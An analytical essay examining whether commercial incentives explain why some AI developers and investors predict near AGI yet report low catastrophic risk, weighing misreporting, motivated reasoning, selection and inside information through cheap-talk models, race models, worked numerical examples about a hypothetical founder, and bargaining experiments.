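# Do commercial incentives explain why some AI developers and investors expect AGI soon but report little risk?

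## The charge, the replies and the four explanations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several large companies say they aim to build it, but definitions vary. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe AGI as AI with intelligence comparable to that of humans, and call anything beyond that artificial superintelligence. "Comparable" is vague, so two people who both expect AGI in five years may have quite different systems in mind.

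A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive, and here a timeline is short if it puts AGI within about ten years. A person's risk estimate is the probability they give to advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. No agreed line separates high risk estimates from low ones, but surveys give a rough comparison. Bengio and colleagues cite results suggesting that many machine learning researchers see a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence, so an estimate of 1% or 2% is low by comparison.

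Some people who build or fund advanced AI report both a short timeline to AGI and a low estimate of its risk. This combination ("the pair" from here on) seems a little odd, because a shorter timeline leaves less time to learn how to control AGI, and one might expect that to increase worry. But the two views are compatible, since someone could think that current training methods will reach AGI quickly and will produce systems that are fairly easy to steer.

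Many of the people who say that AGI is coming soon and poses little risk also have money, a career or standing that depends on AI development continuing. Critics think this stake explains why they express both views.

### The charge

The critics' argument begins with the cost of training the largest models, which a company must pay long before it sees a return. It therefore needs investors who believe in a very large payoff that is not too far off. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would have a net present value of around 10 quadrillion US dollars. The date of the payoff matters as much as its size. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an investor should value a payoff five years away at about 62% of its face value, and the same payoff forty years away at about 2%. Moving the arrival date from forty years to five therefore multiplies the present value of a share by about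 28, even if nobody's view of the technology itself changes. An early date also helps with recruitment, because people would rather join a project that is about to succeed.

A short timeline alone could backfire, because a government that believes AGI is five years away may want to step in. So the company also needs people to think the work is safe enough. A founder who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% would have to explain to legislators and her own staff why she should be allowed to continue, which would be easier if her estimate were 2%. On this view, a person with a stake has reason to say that AGI is coming soon, to raise capital, and that the work is safe enough, to be allowed to keep building, whatever the evidence shows.

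This version of the charge requires only that money and permission go more readily to people who say AGI is coming soon and poses little risk, so it can be true even if nobody is conspiring or lying.

Seth Baum worked out part of the "safe enough" half in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2018). He noted that corporations might develop superintelligence, that they would then have a strong financial incentive to avoid regulation, and that they could draw on existing doubts about superintelligence to do so. Industries that use this tactic usually aim it at officials and the general public rather than the scientific community. But Baum was writing about a possible future, and the doubts he described can include doubt that superintelligence is coming at all. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation might do best to say that AGI is a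 long way off, so the need for capital is required to explain why anyone would say it is coming soon.

### Taylor's post and the argument beneath it

The best-known case about timelines is a 2019 post, "The AI Timelines Scam", by Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. She argued that predictions of near AGI attract funding, and that this and other pressures bias what people say toward short timelines. As evidence that the problem extended beyond a small circle, she cited a survey of technology executives. One commenter summarised the survey as finding that 73% of them expected the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly outgrows ours, in less than ten years.

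Taylor also said she would have written a very different post, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for near AGI convincing. She had already concluded that short timelines were wrong and was explaining why so many people held them. Her explanation is much less useful to a reader who doesn't share that conclusion, since incentives can push people towards a true belief as easily as a false one.

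Scott Alexander, the author of the blog Slate Star Codex, wrote the most substantial reply. His first concern was the use of "lie" or "scam" for what he called "honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning". A critic who calls someone a scammer and then, when pressed, retreats to the trivial claim that everyone has some bias has not defended the serious accusation. Alexander later expanded this into an essay, "Against Lie Inflation", in which he argued for reserving "lie" for statements the speaker knows to be false.

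Taylor did not think the distinction mattered much. She said she had no idea how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying to his investors, but she knew he ran a pyramid scheme. She argued that the dynamics work either way, and often work better when people avoid being aware of them. Another commenter cited Charles Ponzi, who began with a plausible idea for arbitrage. By the time he learned that transaction costs ruined it, he was perhaps already trying to convince himself that he could repay everyone.

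Both seem to be right, but about different questions. Madoff's state of mind doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to give him money. A founder's state of mind matters a good deal to someone deciding what her estimate is evidence of. If she is lying, she has a second, more honest estimate that might turn up in a private email or under oath, whereas if she has deceived herself, there is no other estimate to find.

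Alexander's second objection was that investors' money could not fully explain short timelines. He agreed that business was probably too optimistic, but most of the people he knew who were pushing short timelines worked in nonprofits, and many of Taylor's targets were AI professors. A third commenter answered that nonprofits and universities have their own incentives, because they sell advice, and a technology full of opportunities and dangers creates demand for it. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why some people expect AGI soon and report little risk, since advisers have an incentive to describe AGI as both near and dangerous.

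Others denied that the pressure favoured short timelines. One commenter said that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers in 2019, that the field associated short ones with hype, and that people who remembered earlier collapses in funding feared another. The commenter listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks as prominent researchers who had said AGI was far away. Predicting that AGI was decades away may well have been the professionally safe choice for an academic at the time.

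Alexander's most fundamental objection was that people should not change their minds on learning something they would have learned whether or not the hypothesis was true. He thought somebody could have written an equally persuasive essay arguing that there was a bias towards long timelines, and he suggested surveying AI researchers on what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor replied that she could not have written that opposite essay without lying, and that courts don't throw out a case because a lawyer could have argued the other side. She is right that some cases are stronger than others, but nobody in the exchange measured which way the net pressure ran, which Alexander's survey would have begun to do.

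Six years later, one of the participants concluded that AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people were underrating the technology. This shows that incentives are weak evidence of whether a claim is true, though they may still have done harm.

### Two statements from 2025

Häggström (2025), a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology, argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. He then asks why the companies do it anyway, but keeps his answer short because he considers speculation about other people's psychology "fraught and potentially uncharitable". The possible reasons he gives are the thought that someone else will build it otherwise, a company's belief that humanity needs it in particular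 to get there first, macho confidence about solving the safety problem in time, and short-term company and market incentives. He believes they all contribute.

Häggström sets out to explain why AI executives act recklessly even though they admit the danger. He does not claim that money makes them underestimate it, and he rejects the idea that they are unaware of it, since they have talked about it so much. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25% the same year, and both signed a public statement on extinction risk. His examples are some evidence against the charge, because they suggest that a company can raise money and keep its freedom to operate while its chief executive gives a double-digit risk estimate.

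His evidence is also uneven. For market incentives, he says only that supporting quotes from executives and developers are easy to find. For developers' belief that they are the right people to build AGI, he gives some history, in which the founders' convictions came before their companies. He says DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's combined a similar ideal with distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic's and later xAI's distrusted OpenAI.

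Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", a name the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson gave his own as 2%. This number is easy to confuse with an estimate of the risk itself. A founder who says "2%, so we should go ahead" is reporting both an estimate and a tolerance, and a financial stake could bias either. Häggström points out that risks accumulate if one accepts the same figure for every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below 50% at the 35th release.

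Bengio and colleagues come closer to explaining low risk estimates. They observe that some people consider the risks insignificant compared with the benefits, say they know of no compelling argument for that intuition, and suggest that motivated reasoning may be at work. They cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose 1990 review argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can build a justification that seems reasonable. On this account, developers blind themselves to the risks so they can see themselves as doing good. Their motive may be financial, though Bengio and colleagues also mention self-image and the desire for power. This claim is much more careful than the "scam" charge, and it can also apply to people who own no shares. It remains a conjecture about developers, because Kunda was describing people in general and Bengio and colleagues offer no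 measurements of anyone in an AI company.

Critics also make the opposite charge, that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the story of a potentially hostile superintelligence to "particular corridors of power" rather than to any scientific consensus. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects the charge and adds that arguing about executives' schemes can't establish whether AI is deadly.

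### One founder, four explanations

Suppose a founder named Mara tells investors that AGI is five years away and that the risk of catastrophe is 2%. Her statement could have at least four explanations.

She might privately expect AGI in fifteen years and put the risk at 10%, but give different figures because they help her close the funding round. This is strategic misreporting, which means saying something other than what one believes because it is advantageous.

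Alternatively, Mara believes everything she says, but wouldn't if she had stayed at her university. Since founding the company, she has read optimistic papers generously and pessimistic ones critically, and her risk estimate has gradually fallen from 10% without her noticing any pressure. Motivated reasoning here means sincerely coming to believe what it suits one to believe. Identifying it requires knowing what she would think if she had no stake, which she can't observe any better than an outsider can.

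Or perhaps Mara's beliefs never changed. As a student, she already expected AGI in five years and put the risk at 2%, which is why she started an AI company. A classmate with the same training also expected AGI in five years but put the risk at 20%, and went to work on something else. This is selection, in which people who already hold a belief are the ones who enter, found or stay in a company. It can fill an industry with people who expect AGI soon and see little risk, even if all of them are honest and unbiased by money. Commercial incentives can still play a part, though. If investors turned down ten equally sincere founders with longer timelines before backing Mara, they chose which belief the public would hear without changing anyone's mind.

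Finally, people in AI companies may hold different views from others because they have inside information. Mara has seen unreleased results in which her models improved faster than outsiders expect and responded well to safety training. If that explains her estimates, a sceptic who saw the same results should move towards them. But she may have good reasons not to show them. Commenters on Taylor's post worried about this case. A researcher who thinks it dangerous to reveal why AGI is near can't share the argument or even explain the secrecy, so everyone else has to decide whether to trust her without hearing it. One commenter proposed a partial solution: publish the estimate and state how much of it rests on withheld reasons.

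The explanations can all be true of the same person. Say that the average outsider puts the risk at 12%. Mara held 8% before she had a company or any private knowledge, unreleased results brought her to 7%, having a stake brought her to 4%, and she says 2% in public. The gap between her and the average outsider is then ten percentage points, which break down as follows:

- selection: 12% to 8%, or four points
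- inside information: 8% to 7%, or one point
- motivated reasoning: 7% to 4%, or three points
- strategic misreporting: 4% to 2%, or two points

An outsider who sees only the 12% and the 2% might accuse Mara of lying or praise her sincerity. In this made-up case, lying explains a fifth of the gap, but her stake also lowered her honest opinion by three points.

More talk from Mara won't help tell the explanations apart, because she would say the same thing to investors under each of them. A statement against interest, meaning a claim that would hurt the speaker if people believed it, is harder to put down to salesmanship. Mara would be making one if she told her investors that AGI was twenty years off. A costly action is a choice that would be expensive for someone who didn't hold the belief it expresses. Mara would be taking one if she turned down a good offer for her shares because she expected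 AGI to multiply their value within five years. Even that would show only that she believes her timeline, which she could still have reached by wishful thinking.

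## What each explanation predicts

The four explanations of Mara's figures make different predictions about what else an outsider would find, such as what she tells people who aren't investors and when her estimate changed. Economists and psychologists developed much of the relevant theory long before AI companies were selling shares, and its predictions are more exact than those of the everyday charge that commercial incentives explain such figures.

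### Misreporting

Economists use "cheap talk" for a claim that a speaker can make freely and that nobody can verify or enforce. Mara's claims of "AGI in five years" and "a 2% risk" are both cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has private information and a receiver whose decision affects them both. The receiver knows the sender's bias and allows for it. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and her reports are more informative when the two want similar things.

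Suppose a regulator thinks Mara's true risk estimate could be anything from 0 to 40%, with every value equally likely. He sets his rules to fit the risk he expects, and Mara would like rules that fit a risk four points below her real estimate. If he took her figures at face value, she would subtract four points. He would learn to add four back, and she would then subtract eight, so he couldn't rely on exact figures from her. The most she can credibly tell him is whether her estimate is above or below 28%. He then treats anything in the lower range as 14%, its midpoint, and anything in the upper range as 34%. If her estimate is exactly 28%, she would like him to act on 24%, which is ten points from each, so she doesn't mind which he picks. If her estimate is lower than 28%, she prefers that he act on 14%, and if it is higher, she prefers 34%, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted rules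 ten points too lenient, nothing she said could inform him.

On these numbers, the regulator can infer from Mara's reported estimate of 2% only that her actual estimate is below 28%. That doesn't justify a critic in concluding that she secretly holds some particular higher figure, or an admirer in quoting the 2% as a measurement.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two limiting cases. If speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything, and if their interests are directly opposed, the talk conveys no information. Real statements also vary in how freely the speaker can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to information that a speaker can withhold but can't falsify. A podcast interview is near the first end and an audited account is near the second.

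Mara also speaks to more than one audience. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can make a speaker more or less believable to the first. In one of their examples, a firm speaks to the capital market and to a rival thinking of entering its business. If the firm spoke only to the rival, it would always discourage entry, so the rival would learn nothing. If it speaks to both and cares more about raising capital, its wish to be honest with investors makes it honest with the rival too. If it cares more about keeping the rival out, investors can't believe what it says in public, although they could have believed the same words in private.

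They also describe "mutual discipline", in which the speaker would lie to either audience alone but tells the truth to both together. Claims about AGI timelines could work this way. Suppose Mara convinces everyone that AGI is near. If it is, she gets funding worth 6 and regulation that costs her 4. If it isn't, the funding is worth only 2, because disappointed investors will leave, and the regulation costs her 3. In private, she would tell investors that AGI was near and legislators that it was far off, whatever the truth. In public, she gains 2 by saying "near" when it is true and loses 1 when it is false, so she is honest.

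A credible claim of low risk would undo this. If Mara can persuade legislators that AGI is near and safe, saying "near" no longer lowers her payoff, and she gains 2 by saying it even when AGI is far away. This seems to me the strongest form of the misreporting theory, because it explains why the same person would make both claims. But it works only if legislators believe the reassurance, which is itself cheap talk, and in the model they have little reason to believe it.

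A speaker sometimes does best by saying nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If both will stay as long as they think they have a chance, he keeps them both by not telling them. A founder has a similar reason to avoid giving a date for AGI if investors already assume it is near and legislators already assume it is remote.

So far, admitting to high risk has only brought costs, but it can also pay. Suppose that saying "soon" earns a company 10. Adding "and the risk is high" brings extra attention worth A and barriers to rivals worth B, because safety rules are easier for a large company to meet than for a small one. It also brings regulation that costs C. The company gains by warning people if A and B together exceed C. Consider a developer that keeps its models closed, and a company that sells chips to every developer and so loses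 customers when rivals can't enter:

| Company | A | B | C | "Soon, high risk" | "Soon, low risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Chip seller | 0 | −3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The same theory of strategic misreporting therefore predicts that the developer will warn of risk and the chip seller will offer reassurance. But someone who chooses A, B and C after hearing a company's statement can make the theory fit any statement. The theory predicts what a company will say about risk only if someone works out the company's position beforehand, from its products, its rivals and the laws it faces.

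The commercial-incentive theory can then be tested. If legislators prepare a harsher bill and C rises from 5 to 7, the developer's payoff from warning drops to 9 and it should switch to reassurance. It would fit the theory well if a company softened its warnings about risk as a bill advanced, with no technical news to justify the change, or if an executive gave investors and legislators different figures in the same month.

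### Motivated reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes how an honest person can deceive herself. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion searches her memory for facts and rules that support it, and may combine them into new theories. For example, people who want to succeed academically may recall their successes more readily than their failures and work out why their personality suits academic work. The process feels fair because they don't notice what they failed to look for. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier psychologists.

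Kunda adds that people often have to accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong, because they still need a justification that seems reasonable. The bias should therefore be largest where the evidence is weakest. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe on the relevant scale, so people can reasonably defend a wide range of risk estimates. Timelines are a little easier to check, because developers release new models every few months and people can compare them with what they expected. If this is right, a commercial stake should distort risk estimates more than timelines.

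Her review also describes a dispute from the 1970s, when critics pointed out that people in the experiments might have drawn self-serving conclusions because their prior beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible, rather than because they wanted them to be true. Some theorists thought the question might be impossible to settle, at least for research on how people explain success and failure. The dispute between motivated reasoning and selection in AI is the same, with the views Mara held as a student as the prior beliefs. Laboratory researchers can get around the problem by assigning the stake at random, but the founders of AI companies are not randomly assigned.

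In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Brunnermeier and Parker model how large such a bias should be. They assume that optimism makes people happier now, because they enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, but also leads them into worse decisions. Under these assumptions, the beliefs that give a person the most happiness on average over a lifetime are usually slightly too optimistic, because a little optimism makes the person noticeably happier and barely harms their decisions.

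In a simplified version of this trade-off, Mara's accurate risk estimate is 10%. Each percentage point she takes off gives her 4 units of comfort, and the total harm to her decisions, in the same units, is half the square of the number of points she takes off. The first point adds 0.5 units of harm and the fourth adds 3.5, but the fifth would add 4.5, which is more than the comfort it gives. She therefore stops at four points and believes the risk is 6%. If mistakes did her four times as much harm, she would stop after one point and believe it is 9%.

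Only harm to Mara matters here, and an error about extinction may do her very little. She is one founder among several, so worrying more would probably not save her from a catastrophe that another company caused. An error about timing could bankrupt her if she budgets for five years and AGI takes fifteen. So risk estimates again seem easier to distort than timelines under the model, at least for founders. An employee with share options doesn't have to write the budget, so being wrong about the date would harm her less. Brunnermeier and Parker also find that people in their model overrate investments with a small chance of an enormous payoff, and shares in a young AI company fit that description.

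An earlier model by George Akerlof and William Dickens fits the charge even more closely. Workers judge the danger of an industry accurately when they choose it, and play it down only after they join, to spare themselves the fear. They may then decline to invest in safety equipment.

Colleagues can make this worse. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models groups whose members each choose how to interpret and remember bad news. Denial spreads when other people's delusions are likely to hurt you, because reality is then more painful and you have more reason to deny it too. If their delusions benefit you, reality becomes easier to face. An engineer who thought her employer might end the world, and who couldn't stop it, would be under this kind of pressure to deny the risk. In the model, realism or denial also spreads from superiors to subordinates. We would therefore expect risk estimates to cluster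 by company and to follow the views of whoever runs it, although hiring like-minded people would produce the same clusters.

### Selection

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, and that those most optimistic about human-level AI are more likely to specialise in it. Part of that optimism comes from temperament or a view of history rather than expertise. Because of this selection, experts will expect AGI earlier than a random group of people would if taught the same material.

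AI Impacts found that groups differed in the expected direction in a collection of predictions made before today's language models. It acknowledges that expertise could explain the differences instead, and it lists wishful thinking and self-serving bias as other possibilities. It also notes that sorting people into groups by optimism causes distortion only when one group supplies most of the predictions that everybody else hears.

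A related argument concerns decisions that one person can take for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who could each launch a project that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the world, and each makes an independent estimate of the project's value, with errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. Anyone whose estimate comes out positive goes ahead. If the true value is negative, the chance that at least one of *N* people launches it anyway is

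*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

where *p* is the chance that any one person wrongly judges it to be good. With a true value of −1 and errors that have a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. With four people, the chance of a launch is about 50%, and with twenty it is about 97%.

As Bostrom and colleagues emphasise, nobody in this model is selfish or has a biased estimate. The group acts on its highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. If twenty careful people consider founding an AI company and only the most optimistic does it, commercial incentives aren't needed to explain her optimism. A rational founder would correct for this by estimating what the company is worth given that everyone else declined to start it. In one simple case that Bostrom and colleagues worked out, the estimate a person should require before acting rose from 0.54 with two people to 1 with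 four. A founder's optimism would be better evidence if she had made this correction.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their case for restraint. This is a serious objection to their advice, since many good things began with one person ignoring everyone else. It matters less here, because unusual optimism may be why someone became a founder even if that optimism turns out to be right.

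Selection can produce the combination of short timelines and low risk estimates from a population that is cautious on average. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people with the right training, risk estimates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and timelines average 15 years, with a standard deviation of 5. Both are normally distributed, and nobody has a financial stake in AI. A person joins an AI company only if she puts the risk below 10% and expects AGI in less than ten years. Each cutoff is one standard deviation below the average.

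About 16% of people meet each condition. If the two estimates are independent, about 2.5% meet both, which is 250 people. On average, they put the risk at about 5%, a quarter of the general population's estimate, and expect AGI in about 7.4 years, half the general population's wait. A survey of this industry would therefore find short timelines and low risk estimates even if nobody had lied or changed their mind.

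Assuming that timelines and risk estimates are independent may overstate how many people qualify. If people who expect AGI sooner also tend to worry more, with a correlation of −0.5 between timelines and risk estimates, only about 0.4% qualify, or roughly 40 people. That is still enough to found several companies but not to staff them, so the founders would have to hire people who were less sure, and the gap between insiders and outsiders would shrink.

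Resignations can also lower a company's average risk estimate without anyone changing their mind. If half of the employees put the risk at 5% and half at 25%, the average is 15%. If a fifth of the remaining worried employees resign each year and nobody replaces them, the average falls to about 12% after three years. Surveys taken before and after would seem to show the staff growing calmer as their shares gained value. A researcher would have to follow the same individuals to tell this apart from motivated reasoning.

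Another explanation is that people who expect AGI soon have more reason to say so, as AI Impacts argues in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. Someone who expects AGI in 2150 has little reason to mention it in a book about 2050, and publishers prefer alarming news. Surveys are less affected because most people answer whatever a survey asks them. By comparing surveys with published predictions, AI Impacts estimated that this bias shifts median predictions by less than a decade. The bias explains short timelines but not low reported risk. If people speak up because AGI's approach worries them, the most outspoken people should combine short timelines with high risk estimates.

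Some people, however, join AI companies because they are worried and want to make the technology safer. In the example, another 250 people expect AGI within ten years but put the risk above 30%. If a fifth of them join, the company's average risk estimate rises from about 5% to about 10%, and its average timeline hardly changes. The staff would then fall into two groups, one with risk estimates near 5% and the other near 35%. If both kinds of people join, selection predicts broad agreement among staff about when AGI will arrive and sharp disagreement about how dangerous it is. The staff of a company that hired mostly for safety work could be more worried than the public.

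### Why building AGI doesn't prove a low risk estimate

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that anyone who builds AGI must think it fairly safe. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows them down. Adding firms increases both speed and the chance of doom when AGI arrives. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

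In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Wioletta Dziuda says firms would join a race that risks catastrophe "because other firms are racing." In her account, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Mara's rivals will build AGI whatever she does, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which she would lose 1,000. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. If Mara stays out, her expected loss is 200. If she enters with a one in four chance of winning, she faces the same expected loss but also an expected gain of 20, so she is better off at −180. But even if she were certain to win, her expected payoff would be 80 − 200 = −120, so she wouldn't build AGI if nobody else were building it.

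Her entry may add to the danger. In this example, entering stops being worthwhile once she thinks her company would raise the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. A founder with a very high risk estimate can therefore keep building if she believes her company makes little difference to the total risk, which is a convenient thing for her to believe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race as though the catastrophe didn't exist, however large it is, because it appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the comparison between acting now and waiting. This result depends on the details of the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a different model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common hazard. In that model, low risk sustains a perpetual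 race and high risk rules one out. If it were the more accurate model, continued racing would be some evidence that the firms thought the risk was low.

An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that competition matters more than danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied the maximum risk across three versions of a race and found that unsafe choices depended more on the state of the competition than on the level of risk or the players' attitudes to it. But each player faced a separate, private risk, so the experiment doesn't test the case in which everyone loses together.

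The race model also complicates the payoff table. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the Harris School article that firms may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that asks for rules could be trying to shut out small rivals, or it could be worried about safety and unable to slow down alone. It would say the same thing to legislators in either case, but it might favour different rules. A company that wanted relief from the race should favour rules that bind its largest competitors as tightly as itself.

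### Inside information

If Mara's estimates come from unreleased results, they should change when the results arrive, regardless of her financial position. Researchers at rival companies who saw similar results should revise their estimates in the same direction. AI Impacts points out that if the gap between specialists and others isn't due to bias, one group knows something the other doesn't, and it would be worth finding out what.

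The following table sets out what an outsider would see with full access to Mara's papers and her past:

| Explanation | Her private figures | After she gains a stake | Once the company publishes its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic misreporting | Differ from her public ones | Only her public figures move | Her public figures still follow the audience |
| Motivated reasoning | Match her public ones | Public and private figures drift together | She reads the results more favourably than outsiders do |
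| Selection | Match | Nothing changes | The old disagreement continues |
| Inside information | Match, though she may withhold her reasons | Figures move only with new results | Outsiders move towards her |

Motivated reasoning and selection are the hardest to separate, because they differ clearly only in what happened to a person's view of the risk after they gained a stake. Telling them apart requires a dated record of what the person thought beforehand. Even that record may not be enough, because people can anticipate a stake. A student who plans to start an AI company already has some reason to think the technology is safe.

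### How far to discount a speaker

None of this settles whether the risk is low. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If Mara publishes a technical argument that current training methods produce controllable systems, her shares have no bearing on whether it is sound. But if she says "2%" without an argument, a listener can believe it only by trusting her, and her incentives are relevant to that trust.

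Suppose an honest, informed speaker says "low risk" 80% of the time when the risk is low and 20% of the time when it is high. The statement is then four times as likely when the risk is low (a likelihood ratio of 4), so a listener who began at even odds should now be 80% confident that the risk is low.

Now suppose that half of all speakers would say "low risk" whatever they thought, and the listener can't tell which half. If the risk is low, he hears "low risk" 90% of the time, 50% from the people who always say it and 40% from the honest ones. If the risk is high, he hears it 60% of the time. The ratio of these two chances falls to 1.5, and his confidence that the risk is low rises from 50% to only 60%.

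A founder's reassurance, even when discounted for commercial incentives, still counts slightly in favour of low risk. It is not evidence that the risk is high, because even a speaker with a strong incentive is at least as likely to say "low risk" when the risk is low as when it is high.

"High risk" keeps its full ratio of 4 in this example because only honest speakers say it. The listener hears it 40% of the time when the risk is high and 10% when it is low. This is why statements against interest are useful. But the calculation assumes that the listener knows which way the incentive runs, and in the payoff table a closed developer might gain by warning people. If half of the speakers ignore the truth, and these are evenly split between those who always reassure and those who always warn, both statements have a ratio of about 1.9. Each then raises the listener's confidence that it is true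 from 50% to 65%, and neither deserves extra weight as a statement against interest.

Adding more speakers helps less than it seems to, because founders who share investors, colleagues and reading lists are far from independent. Ten independent speakers with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 58 to 1, but ten such founders would give less.

Selection requires a different correction. In the example with 10,000 people, everyone who joined put the risk below 10%, so a listener who knows that one of them took the job already knows her estimate is low. The number of people who joined is more informative, because if the population's estimates had averaged 10% instead of 20%, about 8% of people would have qualified instead of 2.5%. Someone trying to learn from Mara's optimism should therefore ask how many people with her training considered the same job and turned it down.

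### The people who warn are paid too

An online argument about Mechanize, a start-up whose founders openly want to speed up AI, shows how easily either side can be accused of motivated reasoning. The founders had written an essay criticising the case for extinction risk made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One reader suspected the founders of motivated reasoning, given how much they stood to gain. Another replied that the same suspicion applied to Yudkowsky. This commenter said that MIRI paid him $600,000 a year and would probably lose its donations if he announced that the risk was low.

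Others thought the two cases were far from equal, because success could make a founder of Mechanize a billionaire, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares could probably earn as much elsewhere as they do now. Yudkowsky said he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice. A sceptic asked why, if money stops mattering once a person has enough, anyone should suspect that it sways the heads of the large AI companies, who have far more.

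One of Mechanize's founders said that he had argued publicly against AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start the company. He also thought that people overestimate how much money influences such views and underestimate how much friends do. A commenter replied that this record was a good answer to a charge of deception but a weaker one to a charge of motivated reasoning, because people will give up a lot to keep believing a flattering story about themselves. This seems partly right. His early statements count against the idea that the company created his opinion, but they can't show that he was just as open to changing it after he became a founder.

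His point about friends fits Brunnermeier and Parker's model. If a mistaken belief about extinction harms the believer very little, he can hold whichever belief is most comfortable. That may be optimism for someone surrounded by optimistic engineers, or alarm for someone whose friends all work on AI safety. People on both sides also have a stake in their social standing.

In a separate discussion of why experts on AI risk gave higher estimates than skilled general forecasters, somebody noted that the experts' jobs depended on the risk being high. Someone else objected that this kind of explanation is too easy to vary. One could just as confidently say that developers play down risk to protect their profits, or replace AI with nuclear war or climate change and keep the rest of the argument the same.

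The discount can handle this objection if it applies to everyone. If half of those who warn for a living would warn regardless, their "high risk" also has a ratio of 1.5. One such warning and one founder's reassurance then cancel, and a listener who started at even odds stays there. If only a quarter of the warners would warn regardless, their ratio is about 2.1, and the two statements together leave the listener about 59% confident that the risk is high. The sizes of those fractions are an empirical matter, and they may differ even though both sides draw salaries. The most informative statements would come from people contradicting their own side, such as a MIRI researcher who announced that the danger was small or a chip seller who told legislators that it was large.

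## Experiments and records from other industries

Researchers in law, finance and medicine have also asked whether people with a stake are lying, deceiving themselves, or just the kind of people who end up on that side. An experimenter can assign the stake at random, which rules out selection, and can pay people for accuracy when there is nobody to persuade, which removes most of the reason to lie. Industry records offer neither advantage, but they sometimes show what the same people said or did under different incentives.

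### Learning your side before or after reading the evidence

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the experiment. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and both players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. Each player guessed what a judge had awarded on the same evidence, and earned a dollar for coming within $5,000 of the actual award of $30,560. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without a deal cost each player $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, worth 50 cents in real money.

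Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read everything and made their guesses. Both groups had the same information and incentives by the time they negotiated, and differed only in whether they had known their roles while reading. The pairs who knew their roles first settled less often. Autor notes that the timing made no further difference once the analysis accounted for how the players saw the case, which suggests that the timing affected settlement by changing their beliefs. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction.

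A follow-up gives a better idea of the size of the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same case to 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. All knew which side they were on before they read it. In 26 ordinary pairs, the plaintiff's guess at the award was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, and 65% of the pairs settled. The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their average gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and 96% of them settled.

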